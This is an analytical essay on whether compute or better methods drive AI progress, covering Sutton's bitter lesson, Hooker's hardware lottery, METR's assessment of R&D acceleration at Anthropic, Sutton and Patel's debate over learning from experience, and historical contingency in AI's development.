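Kaplan (2026), an Anthropic co-founder and now its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His main evidence is that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, took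 about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If that is roughly right, these Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which can't account for the difference in what they can do.

Kaplan also compared models whose pretraining loss barely differed. ITHome reports his figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In this case, changes after pretraining added about twice as many points as a better pretrained model did.

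But those changes used compute too. Reinforcement learning requires it, and models such as o3 use more of it by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when such models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that, on a combination of three measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. It cautions that several things changed within a few months, including how much compute models used to answer. One estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates the switch to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made answers much more expensive. A method that turns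 extra computation into better answers is close to what Sutton means by search and learning.

"Algorithmic progress" can cover a new architecture, better training data or a cleverer way to practise mathematics, and Anthropic has not published which of these its gains came from. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), which Gundlach and colleagues cite, attributes most of the progress in pretraining to data. If people chose or wrote much of that data by hand, some of what we now count as better methods is the human effort that Brooks complained was being overlooked. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

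### Acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI

The nonprofit evaluator METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration.

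Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes, with much uncertainty, about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of the analysis on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

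METR ruled out compute as the reason for the *change* in speed, which leaves open how much compute contributed to the speed itself. As an invented example, suppose an index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 20, while training compute grows at the same rate as before. If compute accounted for 5 of the original 10 points, methods now supply 15 of the 20. If compute accounted for 8, methods supply 12. Nobody outside the company knows the real starting split. Training compute is also only part of total compute, because the AI assistants that speed up Anthropic's researchers run on accelerators, as do the experiments they help with.

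OpenAI's account of its own acceleration gives compute a larger role. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in November 2026 (*Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

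In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. He also mentions a concern that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. But OpenAI has recently returned to large gains in pretraining, so it is hard to treat 2023 to 2025, when pretraining seemed to matter less, as the start of a permanent trend.

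### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), an essay posted on the research site SSRN, Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform much larger, older ones, including the Llama and Falcon pair from her 2024 essay. Another example is a model with 8 billion parameters that outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

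Counting parameters makes these upsets look more dramatic than they were. By the same rule as before, the compute was roughly:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

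Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but took only about five times as much compute to train. A fivefold reduction within a year is still impressive, and it shows that compute alone doesn't determine quality. BLOOM took less compute than Llama-3 8B, which was trained on forty times as much text. Llama-3 8B's win over BLOOM is hardly evidence against scaling, because its developers scaled up the data instead of the network. They had a commercial reason to do so, since a small network is cheaper to run. Some small models also learn from the outputs of larger ones, and their compute totals leave out the compute used by the larger models.

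A more basic difficulty is that all these comparisons set a newer model against an older one, so they measure how much methods improved in between. To show that scaling itself is becoming less effective, one would have to find that larger models are no longer much better than smaller ones built with the same methods at about the same time. The small model's developers could presumably have used their improved methods on a large model too. Meta did so, and its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was considerably better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

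The frontier models of 2026 partly support Hooker's argument. GPT-4.5's extra size improved it less than reinforcement learning improved o3, and some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If only compute mattered, any model that used more of it would have outperformed those Claude models.

Larger models still bring gains, though. Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models, has more than 15 times as many parameters as Falcon 180B, although as a mixture of experts it uses only some of them for each token. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reportedly from a new tier of models larger than its Opus line, brought a jump in capabilities. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that training it took about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. The guess is based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, and Kaplan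 says that outside estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. But he was speaking of *most* of the year's models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN.

If Mythos and Fable used far more compute than the Opus models, Anthropic's best results in 2026 came from scaling up as well as from better methods, and Hooker's claim that scaling is dying looks premature. If they stayed near 10<sup>26</sup>, her case is much stronger than the Falcon comparison suggests. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much compute each model used.

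## The dispute over whether language models confirm the bitter lesson

When people cite the bitter lesson today, they usually have language models in mind. A transformer that learns to predict the next token contains no grammar written by linguists, and language models gained most of their early abilities because developers made them larger and gave them more text. DeLong thinks such models have proved the lesson much truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, at least for problems that suit search and learning. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge goes further and names scale as the main reason for every advance from GPT-2's coherent sentences to GPT-6's work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics.

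That is too simple, since nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from work done after pretraining. The more modest claim that neural networks took over language from symbolic AI is hard to dispute. On the Sequoia Capital podcast in August 2026, Sutton recalled that language had long been a stronghold of symbolic AI, and he called the change an amazing scientific breakthrough. But he also estimated that skilled use of language is only 20% or a quarter of intelligence, and he doesn't think language models simply confirm his essay.

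### Sutton's view

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". That knowledge comes from the training text rather than hand-written rules. Models improve as developers add more knowledge, which feels good, and Sutton sees this as the early stage of the pattern his essay describes. He expects systems that learn from experience to supersede language models, which he said would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

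Sutton defines experience as a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards, in which an agent tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model learns what a person said in some situation, which he thinks gives it no goal and no way to find out whether its own answer was right. Patel objected that a model's prediction of the next token can be wrong. Sutton replied that the token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response, and that a model in use doesn't change when the response is unexpected.

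Sutton's 2019 essay was about knowledge that researchers build into their systems. Rogers calls the knowledge in training data a loophole in his argument. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but somebody has to write each training text and decide what it contains. She thinks scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. Developers now select training data by checking which selection raises scores on chosen benchmarks, and she compares this to writing hundreds of patterns by hand in symbolic AI. The comparison is fair with respect to human effort, but a network can learn things from a text that neither its author nor the developer could have written down as a rule, and Sutton's original complaint was about the limits of such rules.

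By August 2026 Sutton had come to call language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He considered them a positive example while the internet had enough text for them to make use of ever more computation, and he expects them to become a negative one because that text is finite. He called synthetic data, which developers generate to make up for the shortage, "a big mistake" because any program that produces it will be far simpler than the world.

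He is now trying to build the alternative. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is too large for any system to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep learning while it works. They eventually want to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan while running on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

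The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example damages what it has already learned. Sutton proposes learning a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new units with random weights that later learning can build on. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* reports that in Oak Lab's tests an algorithm of this kind learned the real pattern in noisy data, while the standard method also learned the noise. These are the company's own early results, from networks far smaller than a trillion parameters.

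### Human text as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel accepts much of this criticism, including that language models learn very inefficiently, depend on a limited supply of human data and don't learn on the job. But he thinks imitation and learning from experience complement each other. He borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

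The practical argument is that an untrained network succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. Suppose a proof is 100 tokens long, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and only one sequence is correct. A network that wrote tokens at random would find the proof once in about 10<sup>470</sup> attempts, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. If pretraining on human mathematics raises the success rate to one in a thousand, the network receives some rewards and reinforcement learning can improve it further. Patel adds that the reward for a whole attempt, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long, carries only about one bit of information. Pretraining, by contrast, corrects the model at every token.

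Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that people and evolution have already done an enormous amount of trial and error, which a system that learns everything from scratch has to repeat. On this view, human text stores the results of computation that others have already done, and using it is a sensible way to save computation.

When Patel raised the idea in the interview, Sutton answered that one could always start with human knowledge and then add a scalable method, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He suggested, while admitting that he was speculating, that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. His best evidence is that AlphaGo Zero succeeded without human games. Patel replies that the original AlphaGo learned from human games and was still superhuman, so the human data did not prevent success and just stopped helping much at large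 enough scale. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, starting from human knowledge was the right choice for many years before it became unnecessary.

Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch, because every game has a winner and so even two players who move at random produce a result to learn from. By contrast, a program that fails to prove a theorem gets no reward, however often it tries. It can begin with easier theorems, and in 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built a program that started from axioms alone, made up its own conjectures and practised proving them. It worked on elementary logic, arithmetic and group theory, which is far from research mathematics.

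### Mathematical proofs and the meaning of experience

The case for starting from human text became much stronger in 2026. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in the same month. That problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step. Laboratories train such language models first on human text and then by reinforcement learning, the combination Patel defended.

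These proofs also answer one of Sutton's complaints. He told Patel that language models are a poor way to do science because nobody knows what information they have already been given, so a correct answer may not show that a model can generalise. Rogers has a similar worry about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems to which OpenAI had privileged access. A model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, although it could still draw on published work on the problem.

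The proofs are consistent with what Sutton said in June 2026, which was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argued that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system has to produce different options, test them and keep using those that work. Pure imitation lacks the testing step. But AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can check what they produce, and he named both as systems capable of true discovery.

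Whether the training of these models counts as experience depends on which part of Sutton's definition matters. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model attempts a problem, a checker accepts or rejects the attempt, and the training program makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model therefore has a goal, and the checker, not a human example, determines whether it succeeded. Sutton accepts this much in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay he wrote with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. The Decoder describes the essay as a call for systems that improve by acting and learning from feedback. One of its examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. By that standard, the training behind the 2026 proofs was at least partly experience.

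Reinforcement learning for language models meets only part of Sutton's definition. The model's weights stop changing when training ends, and people choose the problems and build the checkers. Patel concedes that these practice environments are "human furnished", and Rogers cites Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did. Mathematics also doesn't require what Sutton considers the hardest part, learning how an unfamiliar world works. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that in mathematics, as in Go, the rules are known in advance, so a program can plan with them. He sees no system in the field that learns how such a world works for itself and then plans with that knowledge.

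In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) identifies a different missing ability. He wrote that AI was rapidly mastering formal proof but lacked a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses, as Einstein did for general relativity. The November proofs fit that description in one respect, because people had posed both problems. However, proof and invention are not sharply divided, since a difficult proof often needs new concepts too.

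Part of the disagreement is about what to explain. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* noticed that Patel was thinking of science and mathematics, while Sutton was thinking of infants. Sutton also told Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, which would make even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis progress on the easier part of the problem.

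On the narrower question of how to build capable systems, the proofs are strong evidence against Sutton's remark that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly. They support his older claim that search and learning make good use of computation. They don't show that human text will remain the best starting point, because AlphaGo also looked like the best approach to Go until AlphaGo Zero surpassed it.

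### Welling's reply and the supply of data

Max Welling identified the main issue within weeks of Sutton's essay. Clark (2019) reports in *Import AI 143* that Welling replied that one can't decide whether AI needs human-designed models without asking how much data is available. Welling wrote that researchers don't need to impose much inductive bias if they have enough data, but otherwise have to fill the gaps with human knowledge. A method with few built-in assumptions needs many examples, as in the simulation by Thompson and colleagues.

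Language models confirm the first half of this very well. They succeeded with relatively little built-in structure, in the field that had the most data. Sutton's essay treats computation as the resource that keeps growing, but a network also needs text to learn English.

The second half is harder to judge, because computation can sometimes produce data. Welling's example was self-driving cars. He thought that computation couldn't solve most of the problems and that models needed stronger assumptions, such as an understanding of physics. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, the host Sonya Huang said that many newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed asked how many engineers had worked on the simulators. If engineers put their knowledge of roads and physics into a simulator, the car's network can have few built-in assumptions, but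 its training data still depends on human knowledge.

In chemistry the question remains open. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) asks whether networks that predict the forces between atoms need more data, better data or more built-in physics. It contrasts Sutton's lesson with the view that physical symmetries and conservation laws "are not heuristics but truths about the world". Such assumptions can't mislead a network as a mistaken rule about chess can, although enforcing them may make it slower. Researchers can also generate more training examples by running quantum-mechanical simulations, so cheaper computation helps both sides.

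### Internet text as a lucky input

Welling's point leads to a version of the lottery argument. Hooker's essay was about hardware and software, but a method can also win because the data it needs happens to exist. Billions of people spent decades writing web pages, books, code and forum posts for one another, not to train neural networks. Developers could collect much of this text at very little cost, which gave a method that learns by predicting text a good chance of winning.

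The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros calls data the "unsung hero" of the AI revolution, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*. He compares AI to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers making soup from stones persuade villagers to add vegetables, and the villagers then credit the stones.

A rough comparison suggests that language models depended heavily on the supply of digitised text. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the world had digitised a thousandth as much text, Llama 3's developers would have had about 15 billion tokens, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. They could have built a larger network or repeated the text a few times, but neither is a good substitute for a thousand times as much new text. On Welling's argument, they would have needed more built-in knowledge of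 language or another source of data.

The luck of having this text doesn't explain why the transformer beat LSTMs and older statistical methods, since they could learn from the same text. It does help to explain why learning from text has so far gone further than learning from experience. Javed's example of a hard case is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. No archive records what such a drone should do, so it would have to gather the data itself.

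The luck was also partly connected to Sutton's explanation. So much text is digital because computers and networks became cheap, through the same trend that supplied the computation for training. Some large collection of digital text was therefore likely, but a free one was less likely, because people might have kept most of the text behind paywalls or courts might have stopped companies from collecting it.

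Javed now makes his own lock-in argument. He thinks the large laboratories are stuck because a new kind of learning would perform worse at first, and they can't let their products get worse. That is a plausible reason for a large laboratory not to switch, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the whole field would miss a better method, particularly one that is supposed to need far less computation. Oak Lab should be able to test its ideas without a frontier laboratory's budget, and if they work at modest scale, others will have good reason to copy them.

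### Predictions that could still fail

Language models illustrate why Sutton's claim is hard to refute. A defender of the lesson can call them a general method supplied with computation if they keep improving, or say that they relied too heavily on human knowledge if something else overtakes them. Sutton's own description of them as both a positive and a negative example shows how easily this difficulty arises. The two descriptions are consistent because they apply to different periods, but the negative one is a prediction only if somebody says what will replace language models and when.

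Running out of human text would test Sutton's claim that human data holds language models back, although reinforcement learning could keep the models improving for some time afterward. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for quality and repeated use, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The figures used earlier give a similar date. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, training sets will double every year, from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in 2028.

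In August 2026 Sutton hoped to have a much better form of continual deep learning "in the next couple years", or by about 2028. Javed thought the 20-watt agent could be possible in five to ten years, but Sutton's arithmetic supports only the later date. Sutton assumed that an agent could run on 2,000 watts today and that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a tenfold improvement in five years and the hundredfold one needed in ten. The 2,000-watt starting point is also doubtful, because about three of Nvidia's H100 chips draw that much power and together they hold 240 gigabytes, while a trillion parameters need 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each.

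These deadlines are a better test of Oak Lab than of the bitter lesson, because someone else may still succeed with the same idea if the company fails. Learning during use would not be enough to show that Sutton was right either, because language models may also gain that ability. Javed accepts that the coding company Cursor already does a limited form of this when it updates its autocomplete model from many users' behaviour. A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* points to February 2026 work by the company Sakana AI that turns a document directly into a small change to a language model's weights. Javed also said that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as learning continues afterwards, so his position is much closer to Patel's than the 2025 interview suggested.

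Researchers still dispute whether human text eventually becomes a handicap, and mathematics is a good field in which to test this. They could train two theorem provers with the same architecture, proof checker and total compute, starting one with human mathematical writing and the other with only axioms and a way of inventing problems. The first would be better at small scale. Sutton's view predicts that its lead will shrink as compute grows and then reverse, as happened in Go. If the lead stays constant or grows over, say, a thousandfold increase in compute, that would be good evidence against him, since his argument ought to work well in a field where answers are easy to check.

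For AI as a whole, 2036 is a reasonable date to judge Sutton's forecast that learners from experience would supersede systems that begin with human text, because Javed's ten years run out then. If the best systems for science, programming and robotics still begin with human text, the forecast will have failed on his own side's timetable. A defender could ask for more time but would have to name a new date. If the best systems begin with little or no human text, Sutton will have been right about where AI was going. That would not make Patel wrong, because he already expects language models to come first and their successors to be built on Sutton's ideas.

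## Whether AI's path was determined or contingent

Sutton's forecast concerns what will come after language models. Whether AI had to pass through language models, or even neural networks, is a question about the past, and a yes or no is a poor answer to it. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem suggests a better way to ask it in *Historical contingency* (1997), which treats contingency as a matter of degree. She proposes that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions.

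Contingency is also different from chance. Physics completely determines the path of a marble released on a ridge, but its destination is contingent because starting a millimetre to one side can send it into a different valley. The path of a marble released inside a bowl is also completely determined, but its destination is not contingent because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts.

*Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) applies this idea to science. Possible histories that start close together may diverge, like paths from the ridge, or converge, like paths into the bowl. Bouterse counts an alternative as historically possible if nothing we know about the period rules it out. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could have survived the 1914 attempt on his life, but Julius Caesar could not have worn a watch. By the same test, in 1990 a government could have paid for more parallel computers, but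 nobody could have trained a network on the text of the web.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked the same kind of question about evolution. He imagined rewinding "life's tape" by 600 million years and expected a replay to turn out totally different. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues that some features of a replay may be predictable even when others aren't. In one experiment she describes, 115 populations of the same bacterium adapted to heat over 2,000 generations. Researchers found more than 1,000 mutations, but most seemed to affect two main pathways, and every population coped with heat better than its ancestor had. Improved heat tolerance was therefore much easier to predict than any particular mutation.

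### Independent discovery

The classic argument for determination comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. His evidence is that people working separately often discover the same thing. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases in 1922. Merton had gone further in 1961, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and argued that every discovery is in principle a multiple one, even if only one person made it. In his view, geniuses speed up science but aren't indispensable to it.

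*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) extends the argument to all technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They describe a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design, because each invention depends on earlier ones. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies before they met.

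AI's history has similar cases. By Hooker's dates, researchers invented backpropagation three times, and at least four teams had trained neural networks on GPUs by 2010. If one of those teams had given up, another would have succeeded soon afterwards.

But all four teams used chips from the same industry. Independent discovery is good evidence that an outcome didn't depend on a particular person, but poor evidence about whether it depended on conditions that all the discoverers shared. Merton comes close to this point when he writes that scientists who are far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. The Aztecs are a better test because they shared so little with Spain, but there is no second, isolated chip industry to compare with ours.

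Merton also concedes a lot by requiring that many researchers focus on a problem. Few worked on neural networks in the 1990s, and grants, benchmarks and hardware all influenced what the others worked on. His argument therefore assumes the attention that Hooker is trying to explain.

Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out everything that people could have invented but didn't. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and concludes that technology has more viable paths than we would naively assume. It also questions whether such cases are relevant to a modern economy where every company can copy every other.

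Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that flows down to the valley floor whatever barriers people build. Biologists have had much the same argument about evolution. Gould's opponent Simon Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that inevitably reaches the ocean, as *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* recounts. The paper finds plenty of evidence for both chance and repetition, and treats predicting when evolution repeats itself as the useful task.

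### Treating success as the thing to explain

Pinch and Bijker (1984) argue in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* that historians often treat a technology's success as if it explained why people adopted it. They think the success itself needs explaining. They cite a count showing that only nine articles in 25 volumes of the history journal *Technology and Culture* were about failed innovations.

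Pinch and Bijker's example is Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. For about ten years after its inventor published the process in 1909, hardly anyone recognised its potential, and its prospects worsened during the First World War. Many histories skip this period and go straight from Bakelite's excellent properties to the rise of plastics. In 1918 sellers dumped war supplies of phenol, one of its ingredients, on the market, which made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker leave open whether Bakelite would have become important without the cheap phenol.

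Deep learning seems to have depended on video games in a very similar way. In both cases, demand from buyers with no interest in the new technology made a crucial input cheap. The technology had real merits, but they had not been enough without that cheap input.

Sutton's argument avoids this error only if researchers measure how well a method scales separately from whether it won, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Pinch and Bijker also want successes and failures to have the same kind of explanation. In AI, that explanation can include a method's quality, even if a strict reader might think their rule excludes it, because anyone with enough chips can train the losing method and see how good it is. Bouterse points out that scientific theories are harder to compare in this way. Anyone who agreed that a chemistry based on phlogiston, an abandoned theory of burning, was better than ours would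 presumably adopt it. He thinks we can, at least in principle, compare technologies in use with conceivable alternatives.

Even if Bakelite needed the cheap phenol, some other synthetic plastic might have succeeded without it. "Bakelite succeeded" may therefore be contingent and "synthetic plastics succeeded" nearly inevitable, although both describe the same events. Ben-Menahem's later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), also connects necessity with how events are described, and treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability.

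### Six descriptions of the same history

Suppose history restarts in 1970, with digital computers and a small AI research community already in place, and runs until 2050 with different accidents. The probabilities below are guesses, meant only to show how much confidence should vary from one description to another.

| Outcome | Rough chance in a replay |
|---|---|
| Learning beats hand-written rules on most tasks | 95% |
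| Neural networks become the leading kind of learning | 85% |
| The leading networks are dense and run on accelerators | 75% |
| The leading language model has attention in every layer, as the original transformer did | 40% |
| General-purpose systems learn first from human text | 80% |
| Neural networks take over during the 2010s and 2020s | 55% |

Part of the fall from 95% to 40% comes from describing the outcome in more detail, since dense networks can't be more likely to win than neural networks of any kind. Anyone can make an outcome look contingent this way. The size of each drop is more informative, and so is how much the alternative would have mattered.

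Hand-written rules would probably have stayed ahead only if computers had stopped getting cheaper in about 1980, or if recordings and other data had remained scarce, since an expert's model does better than a flexible one when there are few examples. But companies in several countries were competing to make cheaper chips, so no single decision could have ended the trend. DARPA's blind tests hastened the change in speech recognition, but even without them, customers would eventually have noticed which systems made fewer mistakes. Learning has also beaten rules on both CPUs and GPUs, which is the nearest we have to seeing history rerun with different hardware.

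Neural networks would have lost only if a rival had used growing data and compute equally well. Around 2000 the strongest candidate was probably the support vector machine. Its standard non-linear form compares pairs of training examples, and ImageNet's 1.2 million images form about 720 billion pairs. Shortcuts exist, but a neural network avoids the problem because it processes the images in small batches. This is a reason to expect networks to win on many kinds of hardware. That conclusion is less certain than the conclusion that learning in general would win, because networks have overtaken the other learning methods only once. Their victory did not depend on AlexNet, since Schmidhuber's team had already won four competitions with neural networks.

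Dense networks would have had stronger competition if memory speed had kept pace with arithmetic speed, or if someone had made cheap chips that combined memory and arithmetic, as brains do. On ordinary digital chips, slow memory favours matrix multiplication, regardless of who designs the chip or for what market. The games industry gave AI suitable chips early and cheaply, but engineers would have had good reasons to build something similar even without video games.

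It is much easier to imagine AI developing without the all-attention transformer. Guy Blelloch was publishing on parallel scans by 1990, so the method behind Mamba's fast training was available decades before Mamba. If somebody had built a good recurrent network around it by 2015, laboratories might have scaled up a hybrid first, and the best kernels and years of tuning would have gone to that. Several developers have since moved to hybrids anyway, so both histories might have led by the late 2020s to models with attention in some layers and something that needs less compute in the rest. Taking the longer route through all-attention transformers probably set the field back by only a few months' growth in compute.

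AI development would have started from something other than human text only if developers had been unable to use most writing. A legal ban in one country would have given developers elsewhere an advantage, so several large countries would have had to agree to one. Learning from experience alone would also have required more tasks like Go, where even an untrained network sometimes succeeds. Sutton's case for learning from experience could still prove right in the 2040s even if it is wrong about the 2020s.

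The date of deep learning's arrival is one of the outcomes that could most easily have been different. It might have come five to ten years later without a video games market, or a little earlier if a large company had paid for the computation on CPUs. Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute for a model like GPT-4 first became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That is a short wait, but Nvidia's revenue had grown partly because people were already buying chips for neural networks, so physics alone did not set the 2020 date. If the world had owned a tenth as much compute that year, catching up would have taken less than two more years if compute grew 4.1-fold annually, and almost six if it grew 49% annually.

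### What the two claims leave open

The bitter lesson is mainly about the first two rows of the table. It could be entirely correct even if deep learning had arrived in 2030, run on Japanese chips and used no attention. Hooker's argument mostly concerns architectures and dates, and it could be correct about both even if learning was always going to beat rules. Evidence for one is therefore seldom evidence against the other.

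Neither claim covers ownership, which may matter more to most people than architecture does. One of Barnett and colleagues' own examples is the telephone. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly the same device on 14 February 1876. Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, which helped Bell get the patent. The telephone would soon have existed whoever filed first, but who would own it was much less certain. Similarly, cheap computation may have made powerful AI very likely without making it likely that a few American and Chinese companies would control it.

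Contingency also changes over time. Gould used the word both for unpredictable events and for the way later events depend on earlier ones, according to *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*. Hooker's history contains both. Nobody planned for video games to help AI, but once they had, chip designers built the next accelerators for the networks that had succeeded. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, either one can win at first, but a small lead is enough to decide the winner. Bouterse argues that the science of 2065 was far more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because by 2015 scientists had passed by many of the alternatives. An accidental outcome can therefore become very hard to undo, so showing that the transformer would be hard to replace now is no evidence that it was bound to win in 2017.

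### Forecasting from compute

Someone who accepts the bitter lesson has good reason to make broad forecasts from trends in compute. More compute should allow learning systems to do more, and the forecaster needn't know which company or architecture will come first. Dates are harder to forecast because the trend combines cheaper chips with bigger budgets, and investors could stop increasing budgets after a single bad year. At 4.1-fold annual growth, training compute increases a thousandfold in about five years. If budgets stopped growing and only performance per dollar improved, at 49% a year, the same increase would take about 17 years.

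Raw compute can also be a poor measure of progress. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have badly underestimated most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Hooker's argument gives another reason for caution. Counts of available compute mostly measure how fast chips can multiply matrices, so they are useful only while the leading methods consist of matrix multiplication. If a better method needed other operations, much of the installed capacity would be less useful than it appears. A forecaster who takes this seriously should allow for long delays followed by sudden changes in which method leads.

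Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to achieve it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others. Barnett and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that a technology is easy to restrain when a substitute works about as well. They use this to explain why the United States could nearly give up nuclear power but many countries kept nuclear weapons.

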